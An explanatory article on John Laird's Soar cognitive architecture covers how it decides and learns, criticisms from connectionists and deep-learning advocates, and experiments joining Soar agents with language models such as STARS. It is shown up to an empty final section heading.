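# John Laird's Soar architecture: the objections to it and Laird's replies

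## How a Soar agent decides and learns

Soar is a computer program for building artificial agents, such as robots, simulated pilots and players of games and puzzles. It is a cognitive architecture, a fixed set of memories and processes that an agent uses to store, apply and learn knowledge, whatever its task. John Laird, an American computer scientist, laid the foundations in his 1983 doctoral thesis at Carnegie Mellon University under Allen Newell, one of the founders of artificial intelligence. Laird, Newell and their colleague Paul Rosenbloom built Soar together, and Laird has kept developing it since, mostly at the University of Michigan.

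Soar is also symbolic, meaning that it represents knowledge as explicit structures, such as "block A is on block B", which if-then rules can test and change. Most of today's AI instead uses neural networks, which learn numerical connection strengths from data, and much of the criticism of systems like Soar comes from people who favour that approach.

### What is fixed and what somebody has to supply

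In *Symbolic architectures for cognition*, Newell, Rosenbloom and Laird (1989) took the idea of an architecture from computer hardware. The same computer can keep an inventory or play a game, depending on the program in its memory. On their account, an agent's behaviour likewise depends on its goal, its environment and what it knows, as well as on its cognitive architecture.

Soar clearly separates its architecture from an agent's knowledge. The architecture is a body of C and C++ code that people who build agents never touch. They write rules, and they may also load facts into a long-term memory. According to the official Soar manual, the architecture cannot solve any problem until somebody adds knowledge of how to act. Laird (2021) explains in *An Analysis and Comparison of ACT-R and Soar* that an agent's experience can change what its memories contain, but not which modules exist or how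 they connect.

This makes credit and blame hard to assign. TacAir-Soar, a simulated fighter pilot, has more than 8,000 rules, so when it flies a mission well, a critic can say that the people who wrote the rules did the thinking. A defender can say that a missing rule, not the architecture, was at fault when an agent fails. Both arguments can be reasonable, and much of the dispute about Soar is about which one fits a given case.

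### The decision cycle

Everything in Soar goes through working memory, which holds what the agent currently perceives, wants and has inferred. It consists of triples, such as "B1, on top of, T1", which link up into a graph. The labels have no built-in meaning in the architecture, so the agent would stack the blocks the same way if a programmer called them something else.

What the agent decides about is operators. An operator is an action, either in the world (drive forward, say a sentence) or internal (add two numbers, look up a fact). Laird (2022), in *Introduction to the Soar Cognitive Architecture*, describes a cycle that normally selects one operator and applies it:

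1. Input. New data from the sensors enter working memory, along with anything the agent has just fetched from its long-term memories.
2. Elaboration. Every rule whose conditions match working memory fires, in parallel with the others, and the firing continues in waves until nothing new matches. Some of these rules draw simple inferences. A robot might have one that labels an object as close enough to pick up if it is no more than 8 inches away, so that other rules can test the label and ignore the distance.
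3. Proposal and evaluation. During the same waves, some rules propose operators and others create preferences, which are statements for or against selecting a proposed operator. A preference may be symbolic ("reject this one", "this one is better than that one") or a number that stands for expected reward. Soar withdraws a proposal or a preference as soon as its grounds disappear: a proposal to drive forward lapses when something blocks the path.
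4. Selection. Once the rules have gone quiet, a fixed procedure works through the preferences. It discards operators that any rule has prohibited or rejected, then those that are worse than a rival. It keeps the ones marked "best", if there are any, and avoids those marked "worst". If several remain and the preferences mark them as equally good, it picks one at random, and numeric preferences can tilt the odds.
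5. Application. Rules that match the selected operator carry it out, by changing working memory or by writing a command for the motors. These changes persist after the rules stop matching.
6. Output. The commands go out to the motors or to other software, and the cycle starts again.

Laird estimates that an agent must complete this loop in about 50 milliseconds to act in real time, and reports that Soar does so even with millions of items in long-term memory.

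In Soar, every rule that matches fires, whereas a classic rule-based system picks one matching rule per cycle and carries out its action. Each Soar rule adds a piece of knowledge that bears on the choice between operators, the actions the agent could take. One rule might add that a move is possible, and another that it would wreck the tower. A programmer can therefore add a new reason for or against an action without rewriting the rule that proposes it.

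### Three blocks and a tie

All of this presupposes that the rules settle the matter. Often they don't, and Soar's response to that is its most distinctive feature.

In a simple example, an agent must build a tower from three blocks, with A on B, B on C, and C on the table. At the start, C is on A, while A and B are on the table. Only B and C have nothing on top of them, so there are three possible moves: C to the table, C onto B, or B onto C. A single proposal rule matches three times and proposes all three moves, but the agent has no rule to rank them.

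The selection procedure now has three candidates and no grounds for choosing among them. This is a tie, one kind of impasse, which is Soar's term for a situation where the agent's knowledge is not enough to select or apply an operator. A tie differs from indifference, as in the manual's blocks program, which marks every move as equally good so that Soar picks one at random. *Part V* of the official Soar tutorial, on planning and learning, advises programmers to mark moves this way only when they know that the choice makes no difference. If they don't know which move is best, it advises them to leave the mark out and let the tie arise.

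Soar responds to the tie by opening a substate, a separate workspace with a link back to the original situation and a list of the tied operators. The same decision cycle runs there, but its task is to choose between the moves. For each tied move, rules in the substate propose a new operator to evaluate it. No rule can work out an evaluation in one step, so this causes another impasse and Soar opens another substate, where the agent tries the move on a copy of the blocks. Using a copy keeps the agent from altering its record of where the real blocks are.

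The agent still needs a way to judge the result. Suppose the programmer has supplied a simple measure, the number of blocks already in their final place, counting up from the table.

| Move tried on the copy | Result | Blocks in final place |
|---|---|---|
| C to the table | All three blocks on the table | 1 |
| C onto B | C on B, with A beside them | 0 |
| B onto C | B on C on A | 0 |

Rules compare the scores and create two preferences in the original situation, ranking moving C to the table above both moving C onto B and moving B onto C. This breaks the tie, so Soar selects the move, deletes the substates and sends the command to the gripper. With all three blocks on the table, six moves are possible, and the same look-ahead favours moving B onto C. Three moves are then possible, and moving A onto B completes the tower. Across the three decisions, the agent simulates up to twelve moves.

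This result depends on the measure, which counts correctly placed blocks from the table up. If the programmer had instead counted every block that rests on the right thing, moving B onto C would also have scored 1 at the first step, since B belongs on C, and looking one move ahead would not have separated a good move from a bad one. The tutorial points out that the procedure for copying states and comparing scores is generic, and Soar comes with a ready-made set of rules for it. A good measure for a particular problem can be hard to devise.

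Besides ties, impasses arise when no rule proposes an operator, or when the agent has selected an operator that no rule can carry out directly. Soar uses this last kind of impasse to break big tasks into small ones. An operator such as "move block" leads to a substate in which the agent selects "pick up" and then "put down", and each of those breaks down further into movements of the arm and gripper. The agent can still respond to changes during an impasse. If somebody takes away all the blocks but one while the agent is deliberating, the proposals change, the tie ends and the agent carries on.

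### Turning deliberation into a rule

When a substate produces a result, Soar stores a new rule that would have produced the same result directly, a process called chunking. Soar starts from the result, here the preference for putting C on the table, and finds the rule that created it. Anything that rule tested in the original situation becomes a condition of the new rule. If the rule tested something that existed only inside the substate, Soar traces that item back to the rule that created it, and repeats the process until only facts about the original situation remain. Finally, Soar replaces the specific blocks with variables.

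One rule learned from the first tie would be roughly "if the goal requires a block to be on the table, and one proposed move would put it there while another would stack it on a different block, prefer the first." The exact conditions depend on what the substate's rules tested. The second comparison yields a second rule. The next time the agent meets the same arrangement, these rules fire during the evaluation phase, so no tie arises and the agent does not look ahead. The rules can also help with other problems. Because the reasoning did not use the blocks' colour, the conditions do not include it, and the rules will fire for blocks of any colour.

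Laird says that the current version of chunking produces rules that are correct "relative to the reasoning in the substate", so if the programmer's measure favours a bad move, chunking will store a preference for that move. According to the manual, Soar's summary of a substate can also be too general when the reasoning depended on something being absent inside the substate. Soar does not chunk decisions that rested on numeric preferences, because the same reasoning might produce a different result another time.

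Look-ahead followed by chunking makes an agent faster at what it could already work out. The agent learns something it could not have worked out only if the substate brings in information from elsewhere, for instance by asking a person or recalling a past event. Rosie, a Soar robot that learns tasks from English instructions, relies on asking a person.

### The parts that are not symbolic

Soar began with rules and working memory, and Laird's group has since added much more, including semantic and episodic memory. Semantic memory holds general facts, such as the layout of a building or the meanings of words. Episodic memory stores a snapshot of the agent's situation after every decision, so that a robot can recall where it last saw an object. The agent searches both memories with a partial description of what it wants. When several items in semantic memory match, Soar chooses between them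 partly by how recently and how often the agent has used each one. An agent that has just been reasoning about money, for example, will tend to retrieve the financial sense of "bank" rather than the side of a river.

Reinforcement learning adjusts the numeric preferences. After each operator, Soar shifts the values of the rules that supported it towards the reward received plus the reward it expects from the next operator. The spatial-visual system differs most from Soar's rules and symbols. It holds images or three-dimensional models of a scene. The agent can extract statements from these, such as "this object is left of that one", and can imagine a movement in them to check for a collision before making it.

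Soar is therefore mainly, but not purely, symbolic, and its explicit reasoning still uses symbols. The numbers attached to memories influence what the agent retrieves and learns, but, as Laird notes, its rules cannot inspect or directly change them. Soar also has no automatic way to learn general facts or form new perceptual categories.

### The bet behind the design

Soar rests on the hypothesis, which Laird states openly, that the mind shows enough regularity at levels above neurons for a theory at those levels to account for what it does. On this view, one can describe what a mind does, and build something that does it, in terms of goals, facts, operators and decisions, without simulating the neurons that brains run on. A programmer can likewise understand a program without following the voltages in the chip. Whether minds resemble programs in this respect is an empirical question that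 the example of an agent stacking three blocks does not settle.

In 2022 Laird rated Soar against a list of abilities that a human-like agent should have, many of them from a list of Newell's. He gave eight a "yes", five a "partial" and two, including commonsense knowledge, a "no". He added that a harsher judge would lower many of the "yes" ratings to "partial", since showing an ability in a few tasks does not prove that it extends to all. He thought Soar agents most lacked the ability to "bootstrap" themselves from the architecture and some innate knowledge to competence across many tasks without close human guidance.

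Connectionists explain or build intelligence with networks of simple units whose connection strengths are learned. They and advocates of deep learning, who train very large networks of this kind, doubt Soar's basic approach. Most of their objections are to symbolic AI in general, not to Soar in particular. One is that people have to write most of such a system's knowledge by hand. Another is that the system is brittle, failing sharply when a situation falls outside what its designers foresaw. The third is that it does not keep improving with more data and computing power, as trained networks do.

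## Hand-written knowledge, brittleness and scale: a simulated pilot and a robot taught in English

Long before Soar existed, researchers were arguing about whether to write knowledge into machines or let machines learn it. In the 1950s Frank Rosenblatt, a Cornell researcher interested in how the brain's neurons learn, built an early neural network called the perceptron. He showed it inputs with the correct outputs, and a simple procedure adjusted its connection strengths to fit, so he did not have to tell it what to look for in an image.

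Connectionists think that an intelligent system should get its concepts in roughly this way. In a famous example from 1986, David Rumelhart and James McClelland trained a network to turn English verbs into the past tense. It contained no rule such as "add -ed", but it learned to form regular past tenses, and while learning it made some of the mistakes that children make with irregular verbs. Other researchers soon found many faults in the model, but it illustrated the connectionists' point that a system can behave as if it followed a rule without containing one. On this view, someone who writes rules into a Soar agent has described how thinking looks from the outside and missed the mechanism that produces it.

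In a 2019 essay, "The Bitter Lesson", Rich Sutton, one of the founders of reinforcement learning, argued from track records instead. Sutton claimed that researchers keep building their own understanding of a problem into their programs, which helps at first, but that these programs then lose to simpler ones that make better use of growing computing power. In chess, massive search beat programs built around human understanding of the game. Sutton cites similar cases in Go, speech recognition and computer vision, and concludes that people should build in only general methods for finding knowledge, not their own ideas about things like space and objects.

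Tom Mitchell, who wrote a standard textbook on machine learning, gives the practical version of the objection in *The History of Machine Learning with Tom Mitchell* (2026). He says that researchers tried for fifty years to write intelligent programs by hand, and discovered about a decade ago that training them was much easier and more successful.

Neither Sutton's essay nor Mitchell's remark names Soar, so it is not obvious how well they apply to it. Sutton favours two general methods, search and learning, and Soar uses both. It can look ahead among possible moves and store the outcome as a new rule. This answers part of the objection, but not the part that concerns the rules people write for each agent, or the spatial-visual system, which builds in the sort of ideas about space and objects that Sutton wants left out.

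Mitchell's own history also shows that symbolic knowledge need not be hand-written. In the 1970s, a program developed by Bruce Buchanan at Stanford learned symbolic rules for how molecules break up in a mass spectrometer. From fewer than a dozen examples of one class of steroids, it found rules good enough for a chemistry journal to publish. Arthur Samuel's checkers program of the 1950s was a mixed case. It learned how to score positions by playing against itself, and could beat Samuel after eight to ten hours, but Samuel had thought up the features that went into the score. The question for a Soar agent is therefore how much of its knowledge somebody wrote and how much it acquired. Mitchell seems to regard Laird as part of the story of machine learning, since he included an interview with him, *AI Agents to Model Human Cognition with John Laird* (May 2026), in his podcast series about the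 field's pioneers.

### Eight thousand rules for flying

TacAir-Soar is the critics' best example, because people wrote so much of it by hand. Researchers at the University of Michigan and the University of Southern California began work on it in 1992, under a programme run by DARPA, the US military research agency, to fill training simulations with believable pilots. *Automated Intelligent Pilots for Combat Flight Simulation* (Jones, Laird and colleagues, 1999) describes a system that pursues complex goals and plans in real time, tracks what is happening around it, communicates with people and other simulated forces, and accepts new orders in flight.

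TacAir-Soar's most dramatic use was in the 1997 Synthetic Theater of War, a continuous 48-hour training exercise in which it flew all the US fixed-wing aircraft. By 1999, the Air Force Research Laboratory in Arizona and a laboratory at the Oceana Naval Air Station had the system.

Laird wrote in 2022 that TacAir-Soar and its helicopter counterpart, RWA-Soar, performed all US tactical air missions, whereas Jones and colleagues wrote of "most" of the missions that the US military flies in fixed-wing aircraft. Either range is substantial, and the system's hand-written rules coped with two days of a large exercise in which orders could change at any time. Flying every aircraft is evidence that the system was dependable, but it doesn't show how well the system flew compared with human pilots. Earlier versions had taken part in constrained simulated combat against expert pilots, but that alone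 doesn't show that they won.

Michael van Lent worked in Laird's laboratory on getting knowledge out of human experts and encoding it. He and Laird call this the most expensive part of developing agents that perform tasks like these, and so concede much of Mitchell's practical point.

TacAir-Soar's more than 8,000 rules also made it a good simulated pilot and nothing else. Helicopters had a separate system. When Robert Wray, Laird and others wanted simulated enemies to defend a building against military trainees, they developed another one, MOUTBOT, which Laird describes as similar in spirit to TacAir-Soar. Nothing in his account suggests that TacAir-Soar could have learned either job by practising.

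To reduce the work of writing knowledge by hand, van Lent and Laird suggested that an agent could learn from an expert's instructions, from its own experiments, or by watching an expert at work. *Learning by Observation in a Complex Domain* describes their attempt at the third approach, Observo-Soar, which learned task knowledge from an expert who only had to demonstrate the task. A related system, KnoMic (short for "Knowledge Mimic"), generalised such observations into rules. Laird's group put more of its later effort into instruction.

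### Teaching instead of programming

Rosie, a research project that Laird's group started in 2011, is his most developed reply to the complaint about hand-coding, though it was not aimed at any particular critic. A person teaches the robot a new task through conversation in English, usually while the robot is in the situation the lesson is about. Laird calls this interactive task learning. The aim is for the robot to learn a task from a single lesson, as people often do.

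Suppose a teacher tells the robot to fetch a stapler, and it does not know what "fetch" means. Roughly, the lesson would go like this:

1. Rosie's language rules parse the sentence and look up the meanings of the words in semantic memory. They find nothing for "fetch", so Rosie needs an explanation.
2. The teacher describes either the goal (the stapler should end up here) or the steps (remember this place, find the stapler, go to it, pick it up, come back).
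3. Rosie stores the explanation in semantic memory as a structure that links the new task to actions it already knows.
4. When Rosie tries to fetch the stapler, it has no rule that carries out the new action directly. This causes an impasse. In the substate, Rosie consults the stored description and works through it.
5. Chunking turns that work into rules, so with practice Rosie can fetch things without going back to the description.

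The new rules will also work for a mug if nothing in the reasoning depended on the object being a stapler, just as the block-stacking rules ignored colour. The teacher can now use "fetch" as a step in the next task.

By 2022 Rosie had learned more than 60 games and puzzles, including tic-tac-toe, sudokus, river-crossing puzzles and simple board games. For each one it learned the goal, the legal moves, what counts as failure and any special terms, such as "captured". Laird reports that this was enough for Rosie to understand and play them, but that doesn't establish how well it played. Rosie also learned to navigate and make deliveries on mobile robots, and to patrol in simulation, visiting rooms, cleaning up and raising the alarm if there was a fire.

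All of this depended on a lot of earlier work by people. Peter Lindes built Lucia, Rosie's language comprehension component, around a grammar that ties words and phrases to what the robot can perceive and do. Rosie also needed basic actions to build on, a way to turn sensor data into objects and relations, and knowledge of how to use an instruction, which its 1993 predecessor, Instructo-Soar, had needed too. Four doctoral dissertations at Michigan, by Shiwali Mohan, James Kirk, Aaron Mininger and Lindes, went into the project between 2015 and 2022.

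Rosie still relies on hand-coding, but the code goes into the learner instead of each task. This seems much better than TacAir-Soar's approach, because the same learner can take on a sudoku and a patrol, and its teacher need not know how to write a Soar rule. But somebody still has to supply the knowledge for each new task, in restricted English. Laird admits that without close human guidance Rosie "is unable to get very far on its own", and it cannot form new abstract concepts or actions by itself. Sutton would presumably object that such a method scales with the number of teachers, not the number of computers. A language model might do part of the teacher's job, and Laird's group later tried that.

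### More memory and more ability

Soar's critics and defenders use "scale" to mean different things. When Laird discusses Soar's capacity, he mostly means that an agent can hold a great deal of knowledge without slowing down. Soar's memories for rules, facts and past episodes have each held millions, and even tens of millions, of items while the agents still reacted in real time (about 50 milliseconds per decision).

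Soar manages this partly by keeping working memory small. If a rule has four conditions, and each could match any of 20 items, there are up to 20⁴ = 160,000 possible combinations. With 40 items there are up to 2.56 million. Good matching methods avoid checking most of these, but Laird says that matching still takes significantly more computation as working memory grows. That is why an agent keeps its general facts in semantic memory and fetches them when it needs them. Episodic memory stores only what changed from one moment to the next, but recalling old episodes still takes gradually more computation over an agent's life.

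Learning once made the matching problem worse. In 1990 Milind Tambe, Newell and Rosenbloom described what they called expensive chunks, rules that Soar had learned to save time but that took so long to match that they slowed the agent down. Their remedy was to restrict how agents could represent a situation, so that each condition had fewer ways to match. Creating the rules also adds overhead. Laird, citing tests in Mazin Assanie's 2022 dissertation, says that this overhead is now minimal and that the gains in performance are much greater.

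These are respectable engineering results, but they do not answer Sutton's objection. For Sutton, a method scales if more computing power makes it more capable. A Soar agent with ten million facts may be as quick as one with a thousand, but it will be more capable only if the facts are useful and it has rules that can use them.

Laird's 2022 self-assessment is more informative about breadth. It covers 15 abilities, although he gives the total as 16 because his numbering skips the number 8. He rated eight "yes", including working in real time, reasoning with symbols, using different types of knowledge, and reasoning about the past and future. He rated language, learning, life in a social community, reasoning about one's own reasoning, and emotion "partial". He rated a sense of self and common sense "no".

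Newell gave Soar a "yes" for learning in 1990. Laird lowered this to "partial", because people have to design agents with learning in mind, and agents do not learn new tasks from scratch without the kind of knowledge that Rosie starts with. He does not know whether Soar's weakness in common sense comes from its knowledge or its architecture. Perhaps nobody has put enough common sense into Soar, or perhaps its memories cannot represent such knowledge well or its learning methods cannot acquire it. He wrote that, after forty years of work on Soar, it felt as though essential elements were still missing.

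Trained systems have meanwhile advanced greatly, and the critics' strongest evidence from 2026 may be in mathematics. In November 2026 the computer scientist Scott Aaronson reported, in "I've been drinking wine in my kitchen", that Anthropic and then OpenAI had released AI-written proofs of VP ≠ VNP, which had been an open problem since the late 1970s. The problem is whether certain easily defined quantities, such as the permanent of a table of numbers, are out of reach of any reasonably short calculation. No Soar agent has done anything comparable. The result makes it very hard to maintain that trained networks cannot carry out long, exact reasoning, and it is the kind of success that "The Bitter Lesson" would lead one to expect.

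A proof in complexity theory is not evidence for or against trained networks' ability to learn while acting in the world, though they may turn out to be good at this too. A system looking for a proof can make thousands of false starts and lose only computing time, and a proof checker such as Lean, itself a symbolic program, can then confirm that every step of the finished proof is valid. A robot in a corridor may get only one chance to avoid hitting somebody, and it has to remember tomorrow what its teacher told it today.

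Laird did propose a more direct comparison. In 2022 his group was starting work on a single Soar agent for Atari video games, which he expected could learn to play them orders of magnitude faster than pure deep reinforcement learning. The group planned to give the agent general knowledge about two-dimensional games and simple instructions for each one. Success would show that this knowledge greatly reduces the experience an agent needs, but it would leave open Sutton's objection that writing such knowledge by hand isn't worth the effort.

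### When the wrong rule matches

Soar seems to have a good built-in answer to brittleness. According to Laird, many AI systems either choose at random or get stuck when they lack the knowledge to make a decision. A Soar agent instead reaches an impasse and tries to resolve it by reasoning in a substate. The substate may also lack the necessary knowledge, but the agent has still detected that it has a problem.

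However, Soar reaches an impasse only when its rules fail to settle what to do. If a rule matches but its advice is wrong, there is no impasse, and the agent follows the advice as readily as it would good advice.

In *Requirements for Recognition and Rapid Response to Unfamiliar Events*, Wray, Jones and Laird (2025) discuss situations outside an agent's "design scope", the range of conditions its makers assumed. They distinguish three kinds and illustrate each with a self-driving vehicle. Their discussion covers agents of every type, so the last column is an inference from how Soar works.

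| What has gone wrong | Example | Would Soar reach an impasse? |
|---|---|---|
| The features are familiar, but the agent has no policy for this combination of values | A car trained on roads with limits below 100 mph has to go much faster | Yes, if its driving rules test the speed |
| The sensors pick up what matters, but the agent has no concept for it | A lane-following system has never met snow | Only if its rules for ordinary roads stop matching |
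| The sensors cannot pick up what matters | A car near a volcano cannot tell lava from rock | No, because the rules for rocks match |

Soar researchers have worked on correcting wrong knowledge before. In 1995 Douglas Pearson and Laird presented IMPROV, a Soar system that detected when an action's effects differed from what it expected and corrected its knowledge of that action. This is useful if the agent survives the mistake, but it would not help a car that is destroyed by driving onto lava.

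That is close to the first of eight requirements that Wray and colleagues set out, that an agent must usually survive where a single failure could destroy it. It must also cope with changes it cannot undo, pursue several long-term objectives at once, and manage with a partial view of its surroundings. It should be able to adapt its strategies, match the speed of its response to the time available, keep to its mission when it meets something new, and improve after only a few such encounters.

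They find that no existing approach does all eight. A drone that heads back to base whenever something strange happens may be safe, but it abandons its mission and learns nothing. Extended deliberation can be too slow, and the agent may lack an adequate model of the situation. The same criticism applies to look-ahead in Soar's substates. Combinations of methods come closer. For instance, a robot could replan until a time limit and then fall back on a default action, but a limit fixed in advance may be wrong for the particular emergency.

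Trained networks can be brittle too. In *Evolution and The Knightian Blindspot of Machine Learning*, Lehman, Meyerson and colleagues (2025) argue that their own field largely overlooks robustness to a future that differs in kind from anything known. Brittleness is therefore a weaker reason to prefer trained networks on principle. In practice, though, a network trained on a huge variety of data will presumably encounter fewer completely new things than an agent whose rules a small team wrote.

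Wray and colleagues suggest borrowing from psychological theories of emotion, in which people rapidly appraise how new, urgent or pleasant a situation is and how much control they have over it. An agent could use such appraisals to choose how to make a decision. In a new, unpleasant and urgent situation, it might take the quickest action that seems safe, and if there is no hurry, it could explore or plan. Laird and two colleagues had already used appraisals as a source of reward in an experimental version of Soar in 2009. The broader scheme is still a hypothesis and has not been implemented. It would not obviously help with the lava either, since an agent cannot appraise a difference that its sensors do not register.

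## Joining Soar to a language model: the office robot and the STARS experiments

When Laird gave Soar a "no" for common sense in 2022, his group was already trying to get common sense from language models. A language model is a neural network that learns from huge amounts of text to predict what comes next. In the process it also learns a lot about the world, such as where people keep ketchup. In *Language Models as a Knowledge Source for Cognitive Agents*, Wray, Kirk and Laird (2021) proposed that agents built on architectures like Soar should draw on this knowledge.

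They called acquiring knowledge a "persistent roadblock" for such agents. With Rosie, a person could teach a robot in English, but this was tedious because the teacher had to explain everything. A language model might supply some of the explanations. It covers far more than Cyc, a long-running project to write common sense down by hand, but nobody can tell where a particular answer came from or whether it is right. It also has no information about the room the robot is standing in. The agent would therefore need ways to test an answer before acting on it.

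In *Exploiting Language Models as a Source of Knowledge for Cognitive Agents* (2023), Kirk, Wray and Laird describe three ways to join a language model to an agent. A separate program could collect facts from the model in a database for the agent to consult. The agent could query the model directly whenever it lacks knowledge. Or the model could write the agent's rules. Laird's group chose direct queries because the agent can include details of its situation in them. They recommended that others explore having the model write rules, and other researchers have since done so.

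### The office robot

Kirk, Wray and colleagues (2022) tried this in *Integrating Diverse Knowledge Sources for Online One-shot Learning of Novel Tasks* with Rosie's successor, a simulated one-armed robot that had to learn to tidy an office kitchen. Its 35 goals were to put 30 objects in the right places and leave five doors or drawers closed.

The robot got facts about its situation from its surroundings, such as that there was a plastic bottle on the counter. A human instructor named the task and its parts, and in most versions of the experiment could also describe goals and steps or answer yes or no. OpenAI's language model GPT-3 suggested goals and steps. Soar's look-ahead search found a sequence of up to four actions that would reach a given goal, and chunking stored the result as rules.

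| Sources used, besides the surroundings | Goals achieved | Instructor's words | Yes/no answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instructor | 100% | 757 | 0 |
| Instructor and search | 100% | 603 | 0 |
| GPT-3 and search | 54% | 76 | 0 |
| Instructor and GPT-3 | 100% | 348 | 88 |
| Instructor, GPT-3 and search | 100% | 360 | 43 |

With all the sources together, the instructor used fewer than half as many words as when teaching alone. The instructor also gave only 27 instructions that were more than a yes or no, down from 76. (The paper's text has 37, apparently a slip in subtracting 43 from 70.)

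GPT-3's first suggestion for an action was right 96% of the time, but the robot needed this help least because it could usually find the actions by search. When the robot used GPT-3 only for goals, the instructor accepted just 30% of the suggestions. Without an instructor to reject the bad ones, the robot failed on 16 of its 35 goals. In three cases GPT-3 suggested closing a bin that had no lid, and in three others it suggested putting empty bottles and cans in the fridge.

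### A mug in the dish rack

The next project was an attempt to get better goals. Kirk, Wray and colleagues (2024), in *Improving Knowledge Extraction from LLMs for Task Learning through Agent Analysis*, call their method STARS, for "Search Tree, Analyze and Repair, and Selection". It works roughly as follows when the robot comes across a mug in the dish rack:

1. A person has told the robot to tidy the kitchen and unload the dish rack. The robot sees the mug and has no goal for it.
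2. It fills in a template for a question to GPT-3. The template starts with worked examples, such as a package for Gary that should end up in Gary's office, and finishes with the robot's own task, its location and the mug. The examples nudge GPT-3 towards short, simple sentences.
3. The robot collects several likely replies instead of only the likeliest one.
4. It simulates what would happen if it used each reply. Can it parse the sentence, and does it know all the words? Can it see everything that the sentence mentions? Can it do what the goal requires? If a reply puts the mug in a cabinet and the robot sees no cabinet, that reply fails. So does one that involves moving the dish rack, which the robot knows it cannot grab.
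5. It sends a faulty reply back to GPT-3 with the reason, for example "No. Cannot see a cabinet", and collects a new set.
6. It gives the surviving candidates to GPT-4, a newer model, as a numbered list. GPT-4 returns the number of the most reasonable goal.
7. If a person is supervising, the robot asks whether the goal is that the mug is in the cupboard and the cupboard is closed. After a "no", it offers another candidate. If the person rejects them all, the person has to describe the goal.
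8. The robot works out the steps by look-ahead and carries them out, and chunking turns the reasoning into rules. The next time it finds a mug in the dish rack, it needs neither the language model nor the person.

Kirk and colleagues tested STARS in simulation on three tasks: tidying a kitchen with 35 objects, storing 15 groceries and organising 12 objects in an office. The baseline was their earlier method, which used similar templates but took GPT-3's most probable reply without checking it.

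| | Kitchen | Groceries | Office |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline, no human oversight | 52.5% | 66.7% | 35.7% |
| STARS without GPT-4's selection | 77.5% | 77.8% | 64.3% |
| Full STARS, no human oversight | 77.5% | 94.4% | 92.9% |
| Either method with human oversight | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| User's words with oversight: baseline | 403 | 92 | 184 |
| User's words with oversight: STARS | 127 | 44 | 60 |

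The 100% is less impressive than it seems because the baseline reached it too, since a user who rejects every suggestion must then supply the right answer. STARS reduced the user's work, which became mostly saying yes. In the office task, users accepted 73% of its suggestions, compared with 18% of the baseline's.

The figures without oversight are better evidence that the checks helped. Collecting more replies did not help by itself. Having GPT-4 choose among unchecked replies did not help either, scoring 40% in the kitchen and 21% in the office. GPT-4's choices improved the results only after the robot had removed or repaired unusable replies. In the kitchen task, over 70% of the replies were unusable, and only 13% were both usable and what the user wanted.

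The robot did worst in the kitchen because it could not tell a clean mug from a dirty one. The experimenters counted crockery on the table as dirty, so a mug there belonged in the dishwasher or the sink, but the robot's question did not include this. When they told GPT-4 to assume it, along with a few similar facts, the score rose to 92.5%. Another drawback was that STARS processed over three times as much text as the baseline in the kitchen task. The experiments were also small. Kirk and colleagues ran full STARS ten times per task, and the results varied little, but they ran the other conditions only once.

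All these numbers come from experiments with GPT-3 and GPT-4. A model from late 2026 would presumably produce far fewer impossible suggestions, such as closing a bin that has no lid, so the checks would catch fewer errors. Somebody would still have to specify whether a particular household keeps its cereal in the cupboard or the pantry.

### Does the hybrid concede the argument?

A connectionist could fairly object that Laird's group conceded the argument with STARS. Critics had complained that people must write a symbolic system's knowledge by hand, and the group solved this by getting the knowledge from a trained network. The fact that mugs go in cupboards came from GPT-3, and work on Soar's rules had never produced a comparable store of such facts.

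Laird and his colleagues do not deny where the knowledge came from. They hypothesize that the language model and the architecture make up for each other's weaknesses, with the language model offering broad but unreliable knowledge and the architecture checking it, connecting it to real objects and retaining what works. The STARS results support all three of the architecture's roles. Without the checks and repairs, the robot did much worse, and with them it used only goals that referred to things it could see. After a supervised lesson, it repeated each task perfectly from a two-word command without querying the language model again.

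But some of the checking was needed only because the Soar agent's parser was limited. A reply counted as unusable if the parser could not read it, even if it was good English. Kirk and colleagues call the parser's abilities "fairly modest", and report that one of their main difficulties was deciding whether to get simpler sentences from the language model or improve the parser. An agent that used a language model to understand language would not need this check. It would still need to know what it can see and lift, but that doesn't obviously require Soar.

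The experiments also did not compare STARS with a system that relied on a language model throughout. Kirk and colleagues left out systems such as SayCan, in which a language model picks a robot's actions one at a time, because those systems produce sequences of actions, whereas STARS learns goals. Zhu and Simmons (2024) of Carnegie Mellon University made this kind of comparison in *Bootstrapping Cognitive Agents with a Large Language Model*, but for their own architecture, which borrows the idea of an impasse from Soar.

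When Zhu and Simmons's agent has no rule for a situation, it queries GPT-4 for an action and for a general rule that would have recommended it. If the agent is looking for an egg, for example, the rule should be to search for any object in the places where people usually store it. Training in one simulated kitchen produced 27 rules. Zhu and Simmons then moved the agent to a different kitchen and compared it with one that queried GPT-4 for every action. Both agents had to find objects, slice food and clear the countertops.

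The agent with rules succeeded in all 45 trials and the other in 44, failing once when it searched for a mug and stopped at a cup. GPT-4 processed far fewer tokens (fragments of words) when the agent had rules, about 900 per search compared with about 55,000 when GPT-4 chose every action. For slicing, the figures were zero and about 103,000. These figures exclude the tokens used to learn the rules, so the saving depends on how often the agent uses those rules.

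This supports the claim about retention, but it is not evidence that an architecture makes an agent more capable. The agent with rules also took more steps, 7.5 on average compared with 5.1 for the GPT-4 agent. One rule required the agent to put each object from the countertop into an empty container, so it looked for a new cabinet every time, while the GPT-4 agent put several objects in the same one.

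### Language models that write Soar rules

*NL2GenSym* (Yuan, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) turns a description of a puzzle in ordinary language into Soar rules, an approach that Laird's group had left to others. One language model writes the rules with help from a library of Soar documentation and examples, and Soar runs them. A second model reads the record of the run and suggests improvements, and the cycle repeats.

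They tested it on 100 water-jug puzzles, such as measuring out one litre with a three-litre and a five-litre jug. The system produced working rules for 86% of the puzzles with a Gemini model and 91% with a Qwen model. When the researchers asked a language model for rules directly, it never succeeded without an example and succeeded 55% to 66% of the time with one.

Hand-written rules solved 84% of the puzzles, so the system scored slightly higher than they did. Its rules also needed only about 14 to 16 decisions on average, while the hand-written ones needed about 27,000. However, Yuan and colleagues deliberately kept the hand-written rules basic. A competent Soar programmer would surely have told the agent not to return to a state it had already visited, which is one of the improvements the language models came up with. The hand-written rules also served as the system's first example, so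 it never had to start from nothing.

Still, this is a real answer to the complaint that somebody has to code every rule. Running the rules in Soar gives the language models something definite to correct, and their next attempt can build on the best one so far. Yuan and colleagues acknowledge that water-jug puzzles are much tidier than real problems, that the repetition is expensive, and that another round does not always improve the rules. They did not test whether the language models could solve the puzzles directly. If the models can, this method makes Soar easier to program but gives no new reason to use it.

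### Agents that do without Soar

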